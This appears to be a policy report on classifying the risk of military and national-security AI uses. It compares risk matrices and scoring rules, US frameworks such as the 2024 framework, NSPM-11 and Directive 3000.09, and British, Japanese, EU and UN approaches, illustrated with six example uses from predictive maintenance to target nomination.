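The lower benchmark is also much harder to verify. Telling a 9% error rate from a 10% one takes about 13,500 checked decisions by people and as many by the tool, while telling 5% from 10% takes only 430 of each. Molloy himself points out that combat provides little data, and gives the example of software that has to recognise a Russian T-90 tank. A ministry could therefore seldom show that a second-tier tool had met its benchmark.

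### From four ingredients to a matrix

Blanchard and colleagues designed a longer method for assigning risk classes to autonomous weapons. They add hazard (the source of possible harm) and response (the measures that reduce it) to exposure and vulnerability. A weapon's hazard grows with its autonomy, explosive power, range and mission length. Responses include geographical limits, time limits and remote deactivation, as well as outside audits and clear liability.

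One of these factors can trigger another. For example, jamming might cut the radio link and disable remote deactivation, letting the weapon fly on into a town. An assessor who scored the three factors separately would miss this sequence. Blanchard and colleagues also count risks from regulation itself, such as losing a weapon that would have complied with the law better than the existing one.

The assessor then uses the answers to rate severity and likelihood, and looks up the resulting risk class in a matrix. The paper's illustrative matrix has four classes, from negligible to extreme.

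| Likelihood | Minimal harm | Light harm | Moderate harm | Serious harm | Major harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Low |
| 20–40% | Negligible | Negligible | Low | High | High |
| 40–60% | Negligible | Low | High | High | High |
| 60–80% | Negligible | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| 80–100% | Negligible | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |

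The first row is lenient. A 19% chance of serious harm counts as negligible, whereas under the Department of Defense standard's matrix for hardware, a possible death is a medium risk even if its probability is below one in a million. The two matrices are hard to compare because Blanchard and colleagues don't say whether the likelihood applies to one attack, one mission or a weapon's whole life. That choice can change the class, since a 19% chance of major harm on each mission is "low", but over ten independent missions the chance of at least one such event is 1 − 0.81¹⁰, or 88%, which is "extreme". They present the matrix only as a starting point. A ministry that adopted it would need to specify the period the likelihood covers and use much narrower bands for rare events.

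They next consider the strength of knowledge behind a probability estimate. A 10% estimate from hundreds of realistic trials deserves more trust than a 10% guess. Following the risk researcher Terje Aven, they suggest treating a low probability with weak evidence like a higher one with strong evidence. In the matrix, a serious harm goes from negligible risk in the first row directly to high risk in the second. This gives developers a reason to test, because better evidence can lower the risk class even if the weapon stays the same.

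The last ingredient is risk appetite, the amount of risk a community will accept for the sake of its aims. Blanchard and colleagues express it with a formula from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy:

weight of the principle = (*I* × *V*) / (*C* × *U*)

Here *I* is how badly the weapon interferes with a principle such as distinction, and *C* is how important the military benefit is in the particular case. *V* and *U* are the general values the community gives to the principle and to the military interest. Suppose *V* and *U* are equal and the scale runs 1, 2, 4. A severe interference (4) for a small benefit (1) gives 4, so the principle should prevail. The same interference for a vital benefit (4) gives 1, which is a tie.

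Blanchard and colleagues assign no numbers, because nobody has agreed on any. They would let a forum of armed forces, civilians and humanitarian organisations decide, though they acknowledge that a worldwide community is hard to define. A more basic difficulty is that a tie makes little sense for the principle of distinction, because the law forbids deliberate attacks on civilians however vital the benefit. The formula can therefore help only with choices among lawful weapons and uses.

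### Cox's criticism of risk matrices

Louis Anthony Cox, an American risk analyst, criticized such matrices in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), which Blanchard and colleagues cite. He argued that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of risks, perhaps fewer than one in ten. Very different risks often end up in the same cell. The US standard, for example, classes both one death and a thousand deaths as catastrophic.

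A matrix can give the smaller of two risks the higher rating. The Blanchard matrix does this if severity runs from 0 to 100 in five equal bands. A serious harm of 75 points with a 19% chance has an expected severity of 14.25 and is rated negligible, while a light harm of 21 points with a 61% chance has an expected severity of 12.81 and is rated high.

Cox showed that such reversals are most damaging when severe events are rare and mild ones are common, and that a matrix can then do worse than choosing at random. Many military uses probably follow that pattern, since people tend to take more care where a mistake could kill. He also objected that severity ratings depend on judgement, so two people can rate the same risk in opposite ways.

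Several researchers have tried to repair matrices instead of abandoning them. Blanchard and colleagues describe a proposal by Markowski and Mannan to use "fuzzy" categories with overlapping edges, so that a risk close to a boundary belongs partly to both categories. Duijm replaces the cells with continuous scales and draws uncertainty as a band. Fuzzy edges make the change in rating between 19% and 21% less abrupt, and continuous scales avoid the loss of detail within a cell. Neither helps much when nobody knows the probability, which is the usual problem with a new targeting tool, though Aven's adjustment at least makes that ignorance visible.

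Part of Cox's case also assumes that expected harm is the right measure. If a ministry deliberately treats a small chance of killing people as worse than frequent minor damage, it may want a rating that departs from expected harm. That doesn't justify the reversal above, where the matrix underrates the more severe harm.

The American matrix for software avoids the probability problem by leaving probability out. But nobody can therefore check its ratings against accident rates, so it is better suited to deciding how much work to do than to claiming that one use is safer than another.

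### Worst score, weighted sum or gates

After answering the four questions about a use, a ministry has to decide how to combine the answers. Suppose an assessor scores the surveillance watchlist from 1 to 4 on each question, where 4 is the most worrying. The decision gets 2 because it leads to surveillance but not force. Harm gets 3 because a person may spend years under surveillance. The alternative gets 2 because officials can still choose people from case files. Control gets 4 because the person never learns of the error.

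| Rule | How it works here | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Worst score decides | The highest of 2, 3, 2 and 4 | 4 |
| Weighted sum | Equal weights give 11 / 4 = 2.75, which rounds to 3 | 3 |
| Yes/no gates | Does the software apply force by itself (class 4)? Does its output feed an attack (class 3)? Could an error injure someone (class 2)? Three times no. | 1 |

The same answers put the watchlist in the top, second or bottom class, depending on the rule used to combine them. An official could get the result they wanted by choosing the rule, so a ministry should fix the rule before anyone scores a use.

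**Letting the worst score decide** prevents good answers from offsetting a terrible one, but it puts most uses in the top class. If each of the four answers independently has a 30% chance of being a 4, 76% of uses (1 − 0.7⁴) land there, and reviewers can no longer use the label to decide where to look first. The method also gives an office little reason to fix one problem while another remains.

With a weighted sum, every improvement lowers the score, but good answers can make up for bad ones. A use that scores 4 for harm and 1 for everything else averages 1.75 and ends up in class 2, even if the 4 means hundreds of deaths. The weights are also open to dispute. Giving 70% of the weight to the decision and 10% to each of the others moves the watchlist to 2.3, or class 2. Adding the scores only makes sense if the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 3 to 4, which is hard to believe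 if 3 means an injury and 4 means a massacre.

Gates are the easiest to apply and audit, and both Panwar and Shanahan's hierarchy and Molloy's tiers begin with them. But their results depend on which questions somebody thought to include. A gate for "Could the person affected object?" would have flagged the watchlist. An office can also avoid the top class by describing its software as support.

A mixture can avoid the worst of these problems. Gates work best for legal limits, where no amount of benefit should count, so an unlawful use gets no class at all. The same applies to a tool that does worse than the existing method. For the rest, a small matrix can combine harm with control, much as the US standard does:

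| Worst plausible harm | A person usually corrects errors in time | Sometimes | Seldom or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Low | Low | Medium |
| Serious but not fatal | Low | Medium | High |
| Deaths | Medium | High | High |

The decision that the output informs determines which harm to enter. A use moves to the right if it produces more outputs than reviewers can check. Finally, the class rises by one step if the service can no longer do urgent work without the AI.

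### The six uses

The table applies this rule to the six uses in their usual settings, on the assumption that each service has kept its trained staff. An asterisk marks an answer that informed assessors could reasonably dispute.

| Use | Decision | Worst plausible harm | Does a person correct errors in time? | Without the AI | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive maintenance | Whether to replace a part, which the crew can check | Deaths, if an engine fails in flight* | Usually, because scheduled inspections continue | No change: crews can rely on the schedule | Medium |
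| Translation of intercepts | What to report, which others may act on | Serious, because a false threat can mislead officials | Sometimes, if a linguist hears the recording* | No change: linguists can cover urgent recordings* | Medium |
| Surveillance watchlist | Whom to watch, without their knowledge | Serious, because surveillance can last for years* | Seldom, because the person cannot object | No change: officials can use case files | High |
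| Attack options | How to strike a chosen target | Deaths, if the option endangers bystanders | Sometimes, because a better option may be missing* | No change: staff can plan by hand | High |
| Target nomination | Whom or what to strike | Deaths, if the target is a civilian or a home | Sometimes, because short checks miss many errors* | No change: analysts can nominate by hand | High |
| Missile interceptor | Whether to fire now | Deaths, if the gun hits an aircraft | Seldom, because the crew has only seconds* | No change: a second gun or decoy is the backup | High |

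Four of the six uses are in the top class, so Cox's complaint about poor resolution applies here too. A ministry can learn from the class that a use needs senior approval and demanding tests, but not which tests. The watchlist needs a regular search for people who don't belong on it, while the interceptor needs trials with civilian aircraft nearby.

The dispute about maintenance is mostly about which part is involved. For a lorry's starter motor, the worst plausible harm is minor, so the class falls to low. Since the setting is part of the use, flight-critical parts and lorry parts should have separate entries. If crews stop their scheduled inspections because they trust the software, the class for flight-critical parts rises to high.

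Assessors may agree about what a translation tool does but disagree about how often a linguist checks its output. The risk class rises to high if linguists hardly ever check it or if the service has laid off its linguists. Records of who listened to which recordings would resolve most of these disagreements.

The main dispute about the watchlist is over how much privacy is worth, and no record would settle it. Some officials regard a closer look at data the service already holds as a minor harm, which would lower the class to medium. People who have lived under surveillance might find even a rating of "serious" too mild.

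An assessor who thinks the commander and a lawyer usually catch bad proposals would lower attack options to medium. They may well catch a visibly reckless proposal, but they seem less likely to notice that the tool never offered a safer option, unless staff prepare at least one plan without the tool.

For target nomination, the class depends on how "usually" is defined. A full check that catches 90% of wrong targets seems to qualify, which would lower the class to medium. But in the earlier example of 80 nominations a day, full checks still let through 0.4 wrong targets a day, or about 12 a month, and a medium class would be very hard to justify at that rate. A ministry that uses this rule should therefore define "usually" by the number of errors that get through as well as the share that reviewers catch.

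Shanahan would rate the interceptor as medium because it is defensive. The same rating follows here if the crew's decision to switch the gun on counts as the moment of control. That decision removes most of the danger to civilians in empty sea with good radar and no air route nearby, but very little close to a busy airport, where an airliner may appear after the gun is on. The interceptor should have a separate entry for each setting, and the crew needs to know which one applies before turning the gun on.

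## What official schemes require of each class

Reclassifying an interceptor from medium to high risk has no effect unless some rule depends on the class. Official rules may forbid a use, require tests or a senior official's approval first, or only require the office to record it. A ban makes sense when no safeguard would be good enough. A record takes little effort and helps an inspector find the use later, but it doesn't keep a bad tool out of service.

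### The US framework of October 2024

The *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* accompanied a memorandum by President Biden. The framework applied to AI in national security systems, which are broadly the computer systems behind intelligence, military command and classified information. It singled out prohibited uses, high-impact uses and uses that affect federal personnel. For all other uses, it only encouraged agencies to follow good practice.

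Some prohibitions repeated existing law, such as the ban on using AI to disadvantage someone unlawfully because of race or religion. Others were more specific and barred agencies from inferring a person's religion or sexual orientation from biometric data alone, or from letting AI make the final decision on an asylum claim. Agencies also had to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

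Two of the prohibitions were conditional. An agency could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike if trained staff oversaw the estimates and the agency had rigorously tested the system. It could also circulate an intelligence report based solely on AI output if the report carried a clear enough warning.

A use was high-impact if the AI's output was "a principal basis" for a decision that could create significant risks to, for example, safety, privacy or human rights. The framework presumed this for several activities. They included identifying people in real time from biometrics alone for military or police action, classifying someone as a suspected terrorist when this could affect their safety or liberty, and producing finished intelligence analysis by AI alone. An agency with a high-impact use had to:

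- assess its purpose, benefits, data and possible failures in writing;
- test it in a realistic setting, and not use it if it failed;
- have someone outside the development team evaluate it, as far as practicable;
- check for unlawful discrimination and harmful bias;
- train operators, and guard against overreliance on the AI;
- make particular people accountable, and keep monitoring the system in service.

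The third group covered decisions about the government's own staff, such as hiring, promotion and medical diagnosis. Agencies had to follow all the high-impact practices and also consult the workforce. Where the law and circumstances allowed, they had to tell people when AI had informed a decision against them and let them appeal to a human. The threshold for inclusion in this group was also lower, because the AI only had to be "a significant basis" for the decision.

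An officer who missed a promotion could therefore expect to learn that AI had played a part, while a person on a watchlist could not. The framework suggested complaint procedures, but these were of little use to people who never learned they were on a list.

Agencies had 180 days to adopt the practices, so these were compulsory for only about 13 months before the framework ended.

### What NSPM-11 changed

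On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, which rescinded the Biden memorandum and its associated guidance, including the framework. The new memorandum sets general requirements for all AI that national security agencies adopt, and does not list prohibited or high-impact uses. The AI must be reliable, meaning it performs as required under given conditions, and robust, meaning it keeps working acceptably when conditions change. It must also be steerable and controllable. Commanders and agency heads remain accountable for respecting civil liberties and privacy law, and agencies may not use AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities".

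An office cannot escape these requirements by describing its use as low-impact, which is an advantage over the old framework. But the requirements give officials little help in deciding which uses to examine first. A spare-parts tool and a target nomination tool must both be reliable, but the memorandum doesn't specify how reliable either has to be. The ban on surveillance also adds little, because it covers only surveillance that was already unauthorised or unlawful. The old framework's ban on guessing someone's sexual orientation from their face did not depend on another law.

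The White House argues that earlier administrations slowed adoption with undue bureaucracy and left forces dangerously dependent on single suppliers, while rivals deployed military AI with little regard for oversight. Its *Fact Sheet* (2026) adds that demand for AI within the national security agencies is surging. Some outside groups agreed with at least part of this. Giovanni Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the plans to update military AI policies and recruit technical staff.

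*Speed Over Caution* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from governance to speed of adoption. EPIC accuses the administration of removing guardrails and supporting constitutional rights only in words.

Slow approval can do harm, but the memorandum gives no figures for how much delay the framework caused. Routine tools probably gained little from the framework's removal, because most were never classed as high-impact and so had no compulsory practices. The uses with the most paperwork gained the most, including watchlists, where a mistake can affect someone for years. How much protection is permanently lost depends on the replacement rules, which the memorandum left for later.

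A supplier can also forbid uses in its own terms. Just Security mentions a February 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over using Claude in fully autonomous weapons. Under the June memorandum, no company should be able to prevent the use of an AI system that forces depend on. The memorandum requires agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this and its other policies. If agencies enforce that requirement strictly, suppliers will have less power to refuse a use, and the government's own rules will matter more.

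### The two documents due in September

The memorandum set a 90-day deadline of 3 September 2026 for two documents. One was an update of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, which officials must then review every year. The other was a governance policy for AI in national security systems, from the Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget office.

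Neither document appears to be public as of early December 2026. In the week of the deadline, the Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump's AI mandate* still described the directive's update as a future opportunity. Officials may have finished either document without releasing it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the defence secretary must tell the congressional defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days, so the committees could learn of an update before the public does.

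The governance policy should follow the civilian rules "to the extent appropriate". These rules include the budget office's memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025, which exempts national security systems. For other federal AI, the memorandum has a single high-impact category, which covers systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. Agencies must test these systems before deployment, assess their impact, monitor them, train operators and maintain human oversight. They should also offer people a way to appeal where appropriate. An agency must stop using a high-impact system that doesn't comply, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

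A policy that followed M-25-21 closely would bring back much of the framework's high-impact group, and EPIC's criticism would be less convincing for those uses. But M-25-21 has no list of prohibited uses, so copying it would not restore the old bans. Drafters could also use the words "to the extent appropriate" to leave out appeals, which are the hardest part to reconcile with secret work.

Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon wants a new command for drones and other uncrewed systems to be ready for initial operations by 1 October 2027. The updated directive will largely determine which of the command's weapons need special approval.

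### The senior review of autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the latest public version, requires realistic testing and a legal review for every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon it covers. Some autonomous weapons also need a senior review before formal development and again before fielding.

Three officials must approve the weapon before development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

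The first review mostly covers design. The officials check that people can exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force, and that the design accounts for risks to anyone who is not a target. They also check that the weapon will stop, or prompt its operator for input, if it cannot finish an attack within the intended time and area. In the second review, they look for proof, including test results from realistic conditions, trained operators and a completed legal review. By then, engineers must also have shown that they can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

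The directive doesn't define "appropriate" human judgement. The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls it "a flexible term" because no single level of judgement suits every context. This flexibility is reasonable, since a gun on a ship and a drone over a town need different kinds of supervision. But two sets of officials could reach opposite conclusions about the same drone, and nobody could show that either had broken the rule. US policy does not ban lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to many news reports, so a weapon that nobody can stop after launch could still be allowed.

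The directive exempts four groups from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend occupied bases, or vehicles and ships with people on board, against very fast or massed attacks, and that fire only at objects;
- operator-supervised weapons that fire only at objects to defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic means against objects, such as jamming.

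A commander needs specific approval before using an exempt weapon in a way that falls outside these groups. This partly solves the problem of drones that could become autonomous with a change of orders. A weapon that has already passed review needs a new one if its algorithms, targets or operating environment change substantially, but this happens only if someone recognises the change as substantial.

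Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, told reporters in 2023 that the directive does not cover science and technology research, according to Breaking Defense. Researchers can therefore get quite far in developing an experimental weapon before anyone has to approve it.

The table shows how the six recurring uses fare under the 2024 framework and the 2023 directive.

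| Use | 2024 framework (rescinded) | 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive maintenance | High-impact only if the output is a principal basis for decisions with significant safety risks | Not covered |
| Translation of intercepts | High-impact if AI alone produces finished intelligence | Not covered |
| Surveillance watchlist | Presumed high-impact if it labels people as threats and this could affect, for example, their liberty | Not covered |
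| Attack options | Not listed, but any AI casualty estimates needed rigorous tests and trained oversight | Not covered unless part of a weapon |
| Target nomination | Presumed high-impact when it labels people as suspected terrorists, but not when it picks out buildings | Not covered unless part of a weapon |
| Missile interceptor | Left to the directive | Testing and legal review, but no senior review if a crew supervises it |

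None of the six uses, in its usual form, needs a senior review. Interceptor guns are understandably exempt, because they fire at objects and navies have used them for decades, but the exemption applies equally in empty sea and beside a busy air route. A tool that nominates buildings could fall outside both schemes if its owners decided that an analyst's report, rather than the software, was the principal basis for each strike.

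### Britain, Japan and the European Union

Britain's main rules are in JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive from November 2024 on dependable AI. It applies to AI throughout defence, including office software, decision support and weapons. Teams must assess each project's risks, including ethical ones, and riskier projects need more assurance and more senior approval. Named senior officers are responsible for AI in the main parts of the ministry.

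The British rules are not limited to weapons, so they still apply to target-selection software when it moves from a gun to a staff officer's computer. But a scheme that adjusts its requirements to the risk relies heavily on the team's own estimate of that risk. A fixed list, like the one in the American framework, leaves teams less room to underestimate the risk of the uses it names.

In June 2025, Japan's defence ministry published guidelines for research and development of equipment that uses AI. The guidelines sort equipment into high and low risk, mainly by how far the AI influences the use of destructive force. High-risk equipment goes through a legal and policy review, which is meant to stop any project for a lethal weapon that works without human involvement. A technical review then examines matters such as safety and whether the operator can stay in control. Low-risk equipment gets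 a lighter check.

Because the guidelines sort systems by their influence on destructive force, they could put target-selection software in the high class even if it doesn't fire weapons itself. But they are about developing equipment, so they are less suited to a general-purpose language model that an intelligence office buys and then uses for a new purpose.

The European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and imposes strict duties on high-risk ones. But Article 2 excludes AI systems that public or private organisations supply or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. One reason is that the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. Another, according to the Act's preamble, is that international law is a more suitable framework for military AI.

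The EU AI Act's exclusion for military and national security uses depends on purpose. If border police start using a facial recognition system that an army developed, the Act applies to that use. A company that sells the same system to both the army and the police must comply with the Act, though the army's use remains outside it. This fits the idea of classifying uses instead of products, but it leaves a large gap for intelligence services. An agency that scores residents for national security purposes could avoid the Act's rules and be bound only by national law, human rights law and its own policies.

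### Two tiers in the UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The main proposal is a two-tier approach in which states would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people. Under that approach, a drone that searches for soldiers by itself would be illegal no matter how rarely it made mistakes. A ship's missile interceptor could remain lawful, with limits on where and how crews use it. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, would also ban weapons that people cannot meaningfully control, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*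 (2026).

The United States does not support a ban. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2018 US government paper arguing that automated target selection and engagement can make attacks more accurate and reduce civilian casualties. If that is true of a particular weapon, banning it would lead to more deaths. However, the argument concerns weapon performance and doesn't address the objection to machines selecting people to kill, even accurately.

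A group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument before the treaty's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, but had left open whether it would be binding. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports, citing Reuters, that Brazil, Austria and five other states proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. The treaty's members decide by consensus, so one objection can block a proposal.

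The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. The expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) quotes the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as calling this a "significant achievement" that leaves a binding treaty possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, pointing out that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a call to negotiate an instrument the month before.

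The diplomat who chaired the conference expects the new mandate to help settle which weapons states should ban and which they can allow under regulation, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). That would be useful, but it concerns only weapons. A tool that nominates targets would fall into neither category as long as a person formally approved each attack, so even a strict treaty might not cover the software behind most strikes.

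### Who chooses the class

Under the 2024 framework, each agency reviewed its own uses and decided which were high-impact. This has a practical justification, because outsiders often lack the clearance and the knowledge of how staff use a tool. But the agency also had a reason to avoid the high-impact label, since it wanted the tool and the label meant more work.

The framework gave one official several conflicting jobs. An agency's chief AI officer had to promote the benefits of AI and remove barriers to its use, but also oversee compliance with the risk rules. The officer chaired the AI governance board, and could also waive the required practices. The officer could also serve as the outside evaluator, since the rule excluded only people directly involved in developing the system. Civil liberties officers could not veto waivers, but had to include them in their annual reports.

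Random audits would help, but occasional ones are a weak deterrent. Suppose an honest high-impact label delays a project by six months, and auditors examine one project in ten. The expected delay from cheating would exceed six months only if each false label they found delayed the project by more than five years, and hardly any ministry would hold up a system it wants for that long. If auditors examined half of all projects, a penalty of just over a year would be enough. This calculation assumes that officials care only about delay and that auditors always spot a false label. Many wrong labels are probably honest mistakes, which penalties do little to prevent. It would be simpler to have somebody outside the project choose the class.

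Waivers can weaken the requirements even for a correctly classified system. Under the framework, a chief AI officer could waive a required practice if following it would increase risks to safety or privacy, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". An officer could interpret the second ground broadly. A waiver lasted up to a year and could be renewed, and the officer had to report it to the head of the department and the president's national security adviser within three days.

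The directive on weapons allows the deputy defence secretary to waive the senior review for "urgent military need". It neither defines that need nor sets an expiry date, so its waiver provision is looser than the framework's was. A defence law for the 2026 fiscal year now requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver. This allows some outside scrutiny, although members may be unable to discuss publicly what they learn.

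Secrecy also makes it difficult to judge how the rules work. Each agency had to send the White House a yearly inventory of its high-impact uses, but departments had to publish only the number of waivers. A total of 12 could mean 12 maintenance tools or 12 watchlists. The new memorandum leaves reporting requirements to the later governance policy and adds a classified annex. For weapons, DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that a Pentagon spokesperson said the department could not comment on the review of any particular system. Congress has since required a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons through 2029. An enemy could exploit detailed test results, but it is much harder to see what it would gain from knowing how many weapons passed and how many failed.

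### The advisory label

An office can avoid the most demanding rules by describing a system as advice. Recent counter-drone policy gives offices another reason to do this. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that lawyers should review counter-drone weapons within ten days of getting the necessary information, while systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors, will not face extensive review. This saves effort on a microphone that listens for propellers. But if software connects the sensor to an automatic gun, a sensor error could make the gun fire at a light aircraft, so a review of the gun should include whatever directs its fire.

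In *Defining Autonomy*, a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue for changing the definition so that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike counts as a weapon system in its own right. The current directive bases the category on what the munition does, according to Small Wars Journal's summary of the brief, *The drone is not the weapon. The software commanding it is* (2026).

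This would bring much of the important software under the directive's requirements for realistic testing, legal review and understandable screens, but not necessarily under the senior officials' review. If a person approves every target, the software would probably count as semi-autonomous, which would exempt it from that review. The exemption makes more sense for a missile that a pilot aims at one aircraft than for a tool that sends hundreds of targets a day to a few tired reviewers. The updated directive could end the exemption for software that nominates more targets than its reviewers have time to check.
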